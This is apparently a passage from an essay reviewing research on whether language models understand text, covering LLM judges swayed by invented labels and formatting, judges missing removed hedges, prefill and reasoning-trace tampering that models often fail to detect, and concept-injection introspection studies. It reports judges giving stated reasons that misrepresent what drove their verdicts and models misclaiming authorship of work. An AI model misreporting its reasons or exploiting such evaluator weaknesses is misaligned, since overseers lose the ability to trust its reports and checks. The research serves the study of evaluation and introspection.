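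A model with 8 billion weights wrote solutions to maths and science problems, and a much larger one, DeepSeek-V3, scored each solution from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic, factual accuracy and fluency. Li, Zhang and colleagues had four smaller models, the smallest with 0.6 billion weights, write their own scores for the same solutions. They also trained simple classifiers to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores from the smaller models' hidden states.

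The classifiers did much better than the written verdicts. The verdicts of a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 51 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement when separating logically good solutions from bad ones on a set of competition maths problems. A classifier that used the same model's hidden states scored 84. For factual accuracy on hard science questions, the scores were 50 and 87. So the small model had computed information about the quality of solutions that its written verdicts did not reflect.

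The classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from examples of DeepSeek-V3's scores. A small model might tell good solutions from bad ones quite well and still use a different cutoff from DeepSeek-V3. Even after Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the smallest model on the same examples, its written verdicts did worse than the classifiers. But there were often fewer than 100 examples for each score, and some test sets contained only about 20 solutions.

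A more serious problem appeared when Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on one set of maths problems and tested it on another. For the model with 1.7 billion weights, scores on the simpler task of separating good solutions from bad ranged from 72 to 93 when training and testing used the same dataset, but from 24 to 63 when they used different ones. This is a large drop, although the researchers describe the two sets of results as comparable. Much of what the classifiers learned must have been specific to one set of problems, whereas a grasp of logic should carry over to the other.

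Even a perfect classifier would have matched only DeepSeek-V3's opinion of a solution, which could be wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues also did not alter the hidden states, as the Othello researchers had, to test whether the model used the information in them. Still, the study gives a reason not to conclude that B misread A's log just because B summarized it poorly.

### Why the gap points both ways

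If models write better than they read on some tasks and read better than they write on others, the difference may lie in the tasks. Peyrichou's survey of formal languages offers a way to compare the tasks. A formal grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings of symbols belong to a language. One can use the rules to generate a string or to recognise whether a given string belongs to the language.

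Generating some string or other takes little computation. A program applies rules until no more apply, and for the ordinary classes of grammar the work grows in proportion to the number of steps. The time needed to recognise a string, which means deciding whether the grammar can produce it, depends much more on the grammar. For the simplest class, the time grows in proportion to the string's length. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets, the standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the length, so doubling the length multiplies the time by eight. Some richer grammars need time proportional to the sixth power, so doubling the length multiplies the time by 64. For the most general class, no program can decide correctly in every case.

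Peyrichou argues that generating a string can be as hard as recognising one, or harder, when the string must have a particular meaning or form. This matters because people seldom want just any string. He thinks the real difference is that a recogniser cannot choose its input, whereas a generator may be free to choose its output.

These demands don't carry over directly to language models, which do roughly the same computation for each token whether they are reading or writing it. But the point about choice fits the experiments well. GPT-4 could write any of many acceptable summaries and leave out details it was unsure of, but when choosing between summaries, it had to deal with whatever details they contained. It had much less freedom when writing a ten-word sentence with three words in fixed places, and the gap was often reversed. The same was true of the invented facts, where only one name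 was correct and checking was a yes-or-no question.

The maintenance log could produce either kind of gap. A has many ways to write an accurate entry about the night's work, but it might go wrong if it later had to choose among four entries that differed in one detail. It might also do worse at stating the time of the failure from memory than at answering whether the time was 02:10.

This is only a likely explanation. Davidson and colleagues discuss the 2023 results but leave open why the two gaps point in opposite directions. Freedom of choice also can't explain all of what West and colleagues found, because people faced the same options as GPT-4 without the same trouble.

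### What a gap between scores can show

A crude script that looks for "do not delete" can read but not write, and a script that prints "The backup failed" after a certain error can write but not read. Neither understands anything, so a gap between reading and writing, in either direction, doesn't require understanding. If a model's reading and writing scores still differ after allowing for guessing, the model has two abilities that can vary in strength, but the difference doesn't show whether either ability is understanding.

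These experiments therefore hardly affect Searle's position. His followers may cite a model that cannot answer questions about its own story, but they would deny understanding even to a model that answered every question perfectly. Such failures give more support to critics who argue from models' behaviour, though that support weakens as models improve.

The results fit more easily with the view that words have public meanings, because West and colleagues assumed that a model's article had a definite meaning regardless of how the model interpreted it. Those who think readers supply the meaning would have to say instead that the model failed to predict how a competent person would read the article.

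The invented facts come closest to a case where B grasps something that A did not. Suppose A and B are the same half-trained model. A is asked to name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari and writes the wrong name, but B rejects A's sentence when given it. The consumer view allows for this, since the association between the drug and the disease guided B's response but not A's. But both had the association in their weights, so B did better because its task was easier, not because it was the one using the sign.

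Evidence that models can write what they cannot understand would most weaken the view that one capacity serves both reading and writing. This view can explain why checking a fact comes before producing it by comparison with human memory. A weak trace of a fact may be enough to recognise it but not to recall it, and people don't conclude that someone who recognises a name she could not recall has two separate understandings of it. If the view is right, a model should be able to check almost every fact it can produce.

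The same explanation does not work for a model that writes well about something and then misreads it, because a weak trace should affect writing first. That pattern would be stronger evidence against the view, and so would a model that regularly wrote good examples of a concept and then rejected them. The main evidence for the first pattern is two 2023 models' average scores on whole datasets, which cannot show whether a model misread the same things it had written well. The test on a model's own texts comes closer, since each question concerns a text that people had approved, but choosing among similar summaries may require more than writing the article did. To find out whether models do this, someone would have to ask a current model easier questions about each of its texts and compare its answers with people's answers about their own texts.

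## Whether machine evaluators respond to what a text says

Suppose an LLM judge grades a summary of A's log. If the judge understands the summary, its grade should change when someone edits the summary to say that the old copy is safe to delete, but not when someone only changes the layout. Most experiments on LLM judges have tested whether irrelevant changes affect their verdicts. Fewer have tested the effect of changes in content, which matters more for deciding whether a judge understands the text.

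### A two-part test

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, express the two requirements as probabilities. If *J*(*x*) is the judge's verdict on a text *x*, then

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(x')] \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(x'')]$$

Here *x*′ is an edited version that deserves the same verdict as *x*, and *x*″ is one that deserves a different verdict. *S* measures how stable the judge is, and *R* how sensitive it is to content. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether the verdict should change. A whole paragraph may be rewritten without changing the verdict it deserves, whereas *LexFlip* (2026), a test that uses legal texts, turns a duty into a permission by replacing one French word, "doit" (must), with "peut" (may).

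A judge that gives every text the same grade has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Neither has to read anything, and both average 0.5, so a single combined score would hide the difference. The crude script from the log example fails both halves of the test, because it misses a paraphrase such as "please keep the old one" and would keep the old copy even if the log said "do not delete the new copy".

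Developers more often check a judge by counting how often it agrees with people. This doesn't meet the test, because agreement doesn't show how the judge would respond if the texts said something else. Superficial features can also coincide with what people prefer. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs on features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Given two chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a widely used collection, these programs matched the human vote 67.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In another collection, RewardBench, an attempt to remove the advantage of long answers has left the shorter answer correct in 59.7 per cent of pairs. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without responding to what the answers say.

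### Invented labels

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested the stability of models' judgments by attaching invented labels to texts. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions on Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, and asked them to choose the better text in each pair and briefly give a reason. For example, they labeled one answer as written by a person and the other as coming from an unknown source, or dated one 2025 and the other 1950. They then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

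When the first answer to a factual question had the 2025 label and the second the 1950 label, GPT-4o chose the first 72 per cent of the time. After the swap it chose the first 42 per cent of the time, a shift of 30 percentage points. The other shifts were mostly smaller:

| Favoured label | GPT-4o, factual answers | Gemini, factual answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
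| New over old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With only 100 pairs, shifts of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance, but the larger ones probably aren't. A shift of 30 points means the labels changed at least 30 of the 100 choices. Yet the reasons the judges gave were qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

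Some of these labels may have been relevant. A reader who cannot check an answer has some reason to trust an expert, and a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date. But the date was irrelevant to the stories, since a story is no worse for being old. Relevance also doesn't explain why the judges didn't mention the labels, since a judge with a good reason to rely on a date could have given it.

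In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (February 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. They report average shifts of about 18 points for factual answers and 23 for stories. Qwen3-235B's choice between stories shifted by 74 points towards the "educated" author, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points towards the newer story.

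Labels for gender and ethnicity had almost no consistent effect. The judges treated "written in 1950" differently from "written by a female author", so they were responding to something about what the labels said, not just to the presence of an extra sentence in the prompt. Perhaps their developers had trained them to disregard gender and ethnicity but not dates.

In the follow-up, some judges did mention the labels. On factual questions, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in 46 and 57 per cent of their reasons, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The same two models mentioned ethnicity in 25 and 46 per cent of their reasons, although it barely affected their choices. A judge's stated reasons were therefore a poor guide to what had influenced it, whether or not they mentioned a label.

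A label can also identify the judge as the text's author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges most often gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another model's, regardless of who wrote it. The wording of the request can matter too. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how often 25 judges repeated a verdict when they received the same request twice and when the second request was reworded. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but by much more on grading on a scale than on the other three.

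### Four models interpret Schiller, the Bible and Kant

Grading is a narrow kind of interpretation. Dörpinghaus and Tiemann (2025), in *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?*, asked whether models could apply methods that theologians, philosophers and literary scholars use to interpret texts. They gave four models Schiller's poem "Ode to Joy", a passage from the Acts of the Apostles, part of Kant's essay on enlightenment and the sentence "Good evening, ladies and gentlemen". They asked each model ten times to divide each text into sections, or units of meaning, and count its actors. They reasoned that a model with a coherent method should give similar answers each time, and that different models should roughly agree.

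The answers varied a great deal. Qwen2.5 divided Schiller's poem into anywhere from 7 to 83 sections, while ChatGPT-4 always found between 24 and 27. ChatGPT-4 typically counted 27 actors in the German version of the passage from Acts and 13 in the English one. Dörpinghaus and Tiemann concluded that the models were relying on surface patterns in the language rather than applying coherent methods of interpretation.

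The difference between German and English is the best evidence for this, because translating a story should not halve the number of people in it. The variation in section counts is weaker evidence, because two readers who both understand a poem will get very different numbers if one counts stanzas and the other counts lines. Qwen2.5 may have applied no consistent definition of a section, but the request didn't give one. Even the greeting is ambiguous. Mistral found no actors in it, which is defensible because nobody in the sentence does anything, and Llama 3 found up to four.

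Dörpinghaus and Tiemann had no human readers for comparison, so we don't know how much ten people's counts would have varied. They also didn't test whether the models' answers changed when the content did. Stable counts alone would not have shown much, because they can still be wrong. For the English version of Acts, Qwen2.5 counted 9 actors every time and Mistral counted 13, so at least one of them was wrong, unless they were counting different things. The experiment measured only these counts and did not test whether the models could explain what Kant meant by enlightenment. A follower of Gadamer would not regard counting actors as interpretation at all.

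### Whether the scoring guide decides the verdict

Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A criterion for a medical answer might be that it names a suitable type of drug and a correct starting dose. The verdict should depend on whether the answer does this, so presumably nobody could predict it from the criterion alone.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a program could often predict a model's verdicts on answers without seeing the answers. Four models answered 5,000 health questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, judged whether each answer met each of its criteria. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. On criteria it had not seen before, its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on passes and on failures, was between 80 and 88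 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This result is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. If one criterion requires a log entry to mention the backup and another requires it to identify the faulty component, anyone could predict, without reading the entries, that more of them will meet the first.

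Bagaria and colleagues ran a second experiment to avoid this problem. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers for each of 500 criteria, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. In the 493 usable pairs, Qwen2.5-7B passed the first and failed the second only 37.7 per cent of the time. It did the reverse in 17.8 per cent of pairs and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would get 25 per cent of the pairs right and 25 per cent the wrong way round.

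The counts also imply that the judge passed 59 per cent of the answers that were supposed to satisfy the criterion and 40 per cent of those supposed to violate it. The content of the answers made some difference, though much less than it should have. This may be partly because Mistral-7B could have written answers that did not meet a medical criterion when they were supposed to. The researchers checked the pairs by hand but accept that some errors may remain.

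They also reversed the criteria and kept the answers the same. The verdict changed as they expected in only 16.8 per cent of cases for answers by one model and 32.2 per cent for answers by another. This is weaker evidence against the judge, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its reverse. For example, a log entry that never mentions the backup reports neither that the backup failed nor that it succeeded.

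### When the content really changes

Chen and colleagues measured both halves of the test with seven inexpensive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They asked the judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example by applying it to a larger population. Others made it more confident, such as by changing "may improve performance" to "improves performance". A third group changed only formatting, word order or tone. Three people compared the original and edited versions, and the researchers kept only the edits that at least two of the three classified as intended.

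On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 per cent of the irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9 per cent of the relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1 per cent of the relevant edits, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3 per cent. All seven judges responded more often to edits that widened a claim than to edits that stated it more confidently. They responded to 44.5 per cent of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but to only 21 per cent of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

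The low figures partly reflect a strict standard. The researchers set a score cutoff for each judge so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90 per cent of the irrelevant edits. A change in score that did not cross the cutoff counted as no change, so some judges may have detected differences that the results don't show. The comparison with humans also favours people, because the researchers included an edit only if most of the human readers had recognised it. Still, a judge that misses most removed hedges could give full marks to a summary saying "the old copy is intact" when A had written only that it might be.

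Judges do not all share this weakness. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a test of two judges that had to decide whether edits to a text had preserved its meaning. The edits included planted errors, some of which made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted between 58 and 68 per cent of these changes in strength, even though it had proposed them itself on request. Its instructions allowed minor changes of meaning, so it may have noticed some of them and let them pass. The other judge, a Qwen model, caught most of the changes that gpt-oss-120b accepted, so at most 18 per cent of all the changes in strength got past both.

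Machine evaluators do best when the changes to a text are larger. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited the actions in transcripts of AI agents at work so that 16 transcripts violated the scoring criteria and 16 satisfied them. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations and passed 15 of the 16 good transcripts, so they were not simply failing every transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro also caught 14 violations but passed only 12 good transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 and passed 15.

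The numbers are small, so a difference of three transcripts between judges may mean little. But the results are hard to explain unless the judges were responding to what the agents had done. In the same study, extra spaces and blank lines often changed verdicts on other texts more than paraphrases did. So a judge can respond to a text's content and still be swayed by formatting that doesn't change its meaning.

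These experiments suggest that judges detect large changes in content much more reliably than subtle ones. GPT-4's choices between summaries in 2023 showed a similar pattern. Most of these judges would probably respond if A's log recorded that the backup had succeeded, but they might well miss the difference between "do not delete the old copy" and "avoid deleting the old copy".

### People are swayed too

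A defender of machine judges can reply that labels also influence people, and nobody concludes from this that people don't understand what they read. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, compared people and models. They had 505 people in the United States rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. In one of these, the writer argued that people should keep their traditional fear of snakes because it had saved many lives in Nepal. Four groups read that a person had written the comments, that an AI had, or that one had written them with the other's help. A fifth group received no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels.

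On a scale from 1 to 5, people without a label gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40. People who thought that a human had written them gave 3.35, which is not far below the 3.84 that participants gave to sound comments overall. The labels had no clear effect on the models' ratings, and all three models rated fallacious comments lower than sound ones:

| Model | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
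|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The corresponding difference for people was about 1.4 without a label and about 0.5 with the label "human". So people distinguished good arguments from bad ones better than any of the models when they had no label, and worse than all of them when they believed a person was speaking. The label can hardly have changed how well people understood the arguments, but it changed how much they used that understanding. They also spent less time on comments they credited mainly to a human.

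Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both this experiment and *The Silent Judge*, where a "human" label shifted its choices between stories by up to 22 points. The difference in results is probably partly due to the tasks. Nahar and colleagues had it rate the logic of one comment at a time, while in the earlier experiment it had to choose between two stories with contrasting labels. When two stories are about equally good, even a slight influence can decide the choice.

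People also misreport their reasons. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right, and none of them gave its position as a reason. The judges that praised an answer's clarity after a date had influenced their choice did something similar. Nahar and colleagues collected ratings but not reasons, so their direct comparison of people and models covers the influence of labels, not whether people or models explain their own judgments more accurately.

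### A lapse or an absence

When a label changes a judge's verdict, something other than the text's content has influenced the judge. The judge may still have understood the content, just as a teacher who marks a favourite pupil too generously has usually understood the essay. Changing the task can show whether a judge failed to understand the text or understood it but didn't use that understanding, because a judge that understood should do better when the task makes it use what it understood.

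In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program, with correct labels, reversed labels or none. The labels affected both the judges' choices and their explanations. In one version of the task, the judges first had to write notes on each summary, quoting the source document as evidence. They could not revise the notes, and had to base their scores on them alone. This made the judges markedly less sensitive to the labels.

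The improvement suggests that the judges could assess the summaries but did not always rely on that assessment. It doesn't prove this, since a procedure could reduce the influence of labels without making the judges' notes more accurate. Two other findings support the same interpretation. Small models' hidden states predicted the quality of solutions better than their written verdicts did, and some judges that are open to irrelevant influences still detected most of the violations in agent transcripts.

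The evidence that a judge lacks understanding is strongest when it hardly responds to a real change even with no misleading label present. Llama 4 Scout changed its verdict after about 9 per cent of the edits that mattered and 2 per cent of those that didn't. It may not have grasped how the original and edited claims differed, or may have grasped it too weakly for its score to change often. A different request might bring out more understanding, but until someone shows that it does, there is little reason to think that judge understands the difference between "may improve" and "improves".

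A judge may therefore understand one part of a sentence but not another. For example, it could understand the instruction in A's log not to delete the old copy but miss how certain A was that the backup had failed. The experiments with invented labels cannot show whether this happens, because they never change the content of the texts.

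## What a model has while writing that a later reader lacks

A person who writes a sentence usually knows things about it that readers have to work out. If the engineer had written the log entry, she would have known which copy she meant and what she had nearly written instead. If a language model has similar knowledge while it writes, A could have understood its log line in a way that no later reader could, even one running on the same weights. Researchers have tested this by inserting words into models' answers, altering their hidden states and editing their reasoning notes, then checking whether the models can tell what was done.

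### Writing and re-reading

Each token that a model writes becomes part of its input, just as a token typed by a user would. In a standard model, the hidden state that layer *l* computes at position *i* is

$$h_i^{(l)} = f_l\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(l-1)}\right)$$

The weights determine the function each layer computes, and layer 0 holds only the vectors for the tokens and their positions. The first layer's state at position *i* therefore depends only on the tokens up to that point, and each later layer's state depends only on the states of the layer before it. The calculation doesn't depend on who chose the tokens, so a model that reads a text back with the same weights and the same preceding text computes the same hidden states as it did while writing it.

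In practice, there are small exceptions. Software usually processes a finished text all at once but generates new text one token at a time. The two methods add the same numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding. These differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, but they contain no information about the writer. B must also receive the same tokens that A wrote. If A wrote "unhappiness" as five tokens and B received it as plain text, the tokenizer would split it into three.

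If A's understanding of its sentence lay in its hidden states, A would have the same understanding whenever it reread its whole prompt and entry. The only step unique to writing is choosing a token. The sampling program does this by a random draw, and nobody thinks a random draw understands anything.

### What a later reader can lack

B did not receive the same preceding text as A. Suppose A's prompt contained the error message and a list of files that showed Monday's backup as the last intact one. A's hidden state at "copy" could then reflect that the copy was Monday's, but B's could not, because B received the log line after some instructions about disk space. A can also lose context. Some developers remove a model's reasoning notes from the conversation before its next turn, so the model has to continue from its answer without the notes that led to it.

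A later reader may also have different weights. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. They measured each model's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was about 0.1 to 0.6 bits per token for models with around 70 billion weights and almost zero for models with around 2 billion.

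The models were reading finished answers, so this advantage didn't depend on remembering that they had written them. A model's own text was easier for it to predict. A model trained only to predict text, with no further training as an assistant, didn't have the advantage. In another model, it appeared early in assistant training, but only for text marked as the assistant's own turn. B receives A's entry as part of a message from someone else, so the same words could affect it differently even if A and B were the same model.

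The log also leaves out the probabilities from which the sampling program drew each word. If a word had probability *p*, its surprise in bits is

$$S = -\log_2 p$$

Suppose A gave the word "delete" a probability of 0.7, so its appearance carries about 0.5 bits of surprise. If someone else inserted a word that A had given a probability of 0.001, that word would carry about 10 bits. The log doesn't show this difference. A model with A's weights and A's preceding text could recompute both figures, but any other reader would have to estimate them.

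Even the exact probabilities don't show who chose a word, because a sampling program will occasionally draw a very unlikely one. Suppose somebody replaces one word in a hundred and would pick this particular replacement one time in ten. The probability that the 10-bit word is an insertion is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.5$$

For the word with probability 0.7, the same calculation gives about 0.001. A model that could detect how improbable a word was under its own predictions would therefore have some evidence about whether it had generated that word, but seldom proof.

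### Disowning an inserted word

A prefill is text that someone else places in a model's reply as if the model had written it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used prefills to test whether models consult their earlier hidden states. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident, which was correct in that they hadn't chosen the word.

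Any reader might call "bread" an odd response to a sentence about something else. Lindsey therefore repeated the test with the same text, but altered the hidden states that Claude Opus 4.1 had computed for the sentence before the reply began. He recorded the model's states when the topic was bread, subtracted its average states for other topics, and added the difference to its states for the sentence. The model then accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for saying it.

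Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs. Injecting the concept that matched the prefilled word reduced the disavowals more than injecting an unrelated concept did, and injecting the matching concept after the word had no similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on whether the word fitted the states the model had been in before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and appeared to some degree in many other Claude models. Injection worked only in a certain range of layers, and in Opus 4.1 it worked best slightly over halfway through the model.

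The experiment is limited because Lindsey used very few wordings of the question and injected states never occur in normal use. The injection may also have worked by changing what the sentence suggested to the model, so that "bread" became a natural response to it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but a reader can copy a sentence accurately and still have unusual associations with it. In a game of word association, having such an association may be all that "intending to say bread" means.

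G. and Lindsey ran a related experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, using states from a real prompt instead of an artificial injection. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that attention can use at later positions. The researchers gave the model an open request, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and afterwards asked it whether the beginning of its answer was a prefill. They then replaced the vectors stored for that request with vectors from a specific request, such as one to describe haggis.

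The swap changed the model's report in both directions. When the model had chosen its own food and correctly reported no prefill, putting in the haggis vectors could make it report one. This worked for all eight topics the researchers tried, but it depended on when they made the swap. When they had inserted the opening "Haggis is", the model usually detected it, and putting in the haggis vectors stopped the detection. Across the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the swap lowered the probability of the model reporting a prefill from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model must have been comparing the answer with the stored vectors just before giving its verdict.

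G. and Lindsey describe the stored vectors as the model's intent, but the vectors also contained the request. After the swap, the model was in effect looking back at an instruction to describe haggis, so it had reason to think something was wrong with an answer about pizza, whatever it had intended. The swap alone therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on a stored intention or a stored question. The detections before the swap are better evidence of something like an intention. Haggis is a good answer to a request for a food, so to flag "Haggis is", the model needed some information about what it would have said instead, or how it would have begun.

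The word "intention" makes this information sound more private than it is. In both experiments, the model computed the relevant states from the prompt before it started the answer. Another copy of the model, given the same prompt, would compute the same states and could make the same comparison. The copy would need A's prompt, which the log doesn't include.

### Clues that any reader could use

Tests with longer prefills better show how often models detect them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text that favoured the option the model had not chosen and asked it whether any of its earlier output was a prefill.

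Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where the text was, and never flagged an untouched reply. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning. The researchers also recorded whether the model went along with the inserted preference or returned to its own, and the two measures often disagreed:

| Place of the inserted text | Flagged it but went along | Returned to its own choice without flagging it |
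|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning notes | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

A model can therefore act on a stable preference without recognising that someone else wrote the text that conflicts with that preference. It can also recognise this and leave the text unchanged.

Much of the detection depended on style. When Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often, but the rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their original choice. Examples that imitated the model's own responses made explicit detection less common. In other tests, Opus 4.5 used hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim authorship of programming work that had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most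 of its own successful work.

A stranger could use any of these clues. An editor can notice that a paragraph sounds unlike its author without knowing what the author was thinking. In the experiments with injected or swapped states, the text stayed the same, so the change in the models' reports must have come from the states. Detection rates in ordinary text show only that a model distinguished its words from someone else's, not whether it used its internal states to do so.

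Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether models could tell when their reasoning traces, the notes that many models write before their final answer, had been changed. They altered half of the traces and warned four large open models of possible changes. The models did only slightly better than guessing, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace or replaced the whole trace with another model's. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

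The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces. When Napa and colleagues told them that a trace contained one irrelevant extra step, the models found it between 42.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time on one set of questions. They located a missing or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time. A careful reader can spot an irrelevant step without knowing the original wording, which is needed to spot a paraphrase.

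The study could not include the leading commercial models, because their developers don't let users prefill reasoning. But the contrast with "bread" makes sense even for a single model. Few one-word replies would fit what the model expected, while a long trace could have continued in many acceptable ways, so the model may have no definite expectation for an altered step to violate.

### Noticing that something is wrong

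A model may be affected by an inserted word and never mention it. G. and Lindsey measured how one token changes a model's uncertainty about the next:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

Here *H* is the model's uncertainty before the token, *S* is the token's surprise and *H*′ is the uncertainty afterwards. A token that is more surprising than expected tends to raise the model's uncertainty about what comes next. The sensitivity *a* was similar in chats and web text, but β was close to zero in web text and strongly negative in chats, so in chats the model's uncertainty fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers also found hidden states that tracked surprise, and altering them changed the model's uncertainty.

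The model did not use this signal when it reported a prefill. G. and Lindsey split the effect of their haggis swap into a part within the states for surprise and uncertainty and a part outside them. The first part did not change the model's verdict, and the second changed it just as the full swap had. So a model can use different internal states to respond to an unlikely word and to judge whether the word was its own.

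In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tampered with the answers of 19 open models while they were writing them. Each model answered 100 factual questions, and whenever it wrote "the", software substituted an unrelated word such as "canoe" or "scarf". Average surprise rose after the substitutions in all 19 models, by about 0.1 to 0.8 bits per token. The models remarked on an odd word in 1 to 46 per cent of replies, but said that a word had been switched in fewer than one in a thousand. Most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the strange word.

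Any reader, including a model reading someone else's answer, would find a text full of out-of-place words harder to predict, so the rise in surprise doesn't show that the models registered an attack on their own output. The replies that commented on these words usually gave an innocent but false cause. When "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, one model apologised for its mistake and said that it had meant to write "That's all!", although the word it had given the highest probability was "the".

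Work on injected concepts suggests why models get the cause wrong. In the usual test, a researcher tells a model that she may have injected a "thought" into its hidden states, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Lindsey found that Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions, with practically no false alarms. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports the same rate for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance collapsed when the researchers changed the form of the question. The small model also correctly identified the injection's strength, from four possible levels, 70 per cent of the time.

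Knowing how strong a disturbance is doesn't require knowing what it is about. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated noticing from naming in two of the largest open models. They injected 821 concepts at various layers, and their success rates depended heavily on the layer:

| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
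| Qwen3-235B | 3.6 to 53.9% | 1.3 to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3 to 31.7% | 0.7 to 12.9% |

Neither model claimed to detect anything in the trials without an injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. Its other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

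Some of the claims to notice an injected thought may reflect a general tendency to say yes. At one setting, injections also led Qwen to say in 29 per cent of its coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

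Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a similar separation between detecting an injected concept and naming it in Gemma 3 27B. Some features responded to many different injections by suppressing later features that otherwise made the model answer no. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The model also detected more injections than it normally reported. Removing a pattern of activity linked to refusals raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, though false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

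These results are compatible with the "bread" experiment, where an unrelated concept had less effect than the matching one, because checking whether a word fits an earlier state is easier than describing that state. A person who has forgotten a name may be sure that it wasn't "Derek" and still be unable to say what it was. Similarly, a model could use the content of an earlier state to reject a word but fail to put that content into words. Lindsey also found that the two tests depended on different layers, so success in one doesn't imply success in the other.

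### What a reasoning trace does for its writer

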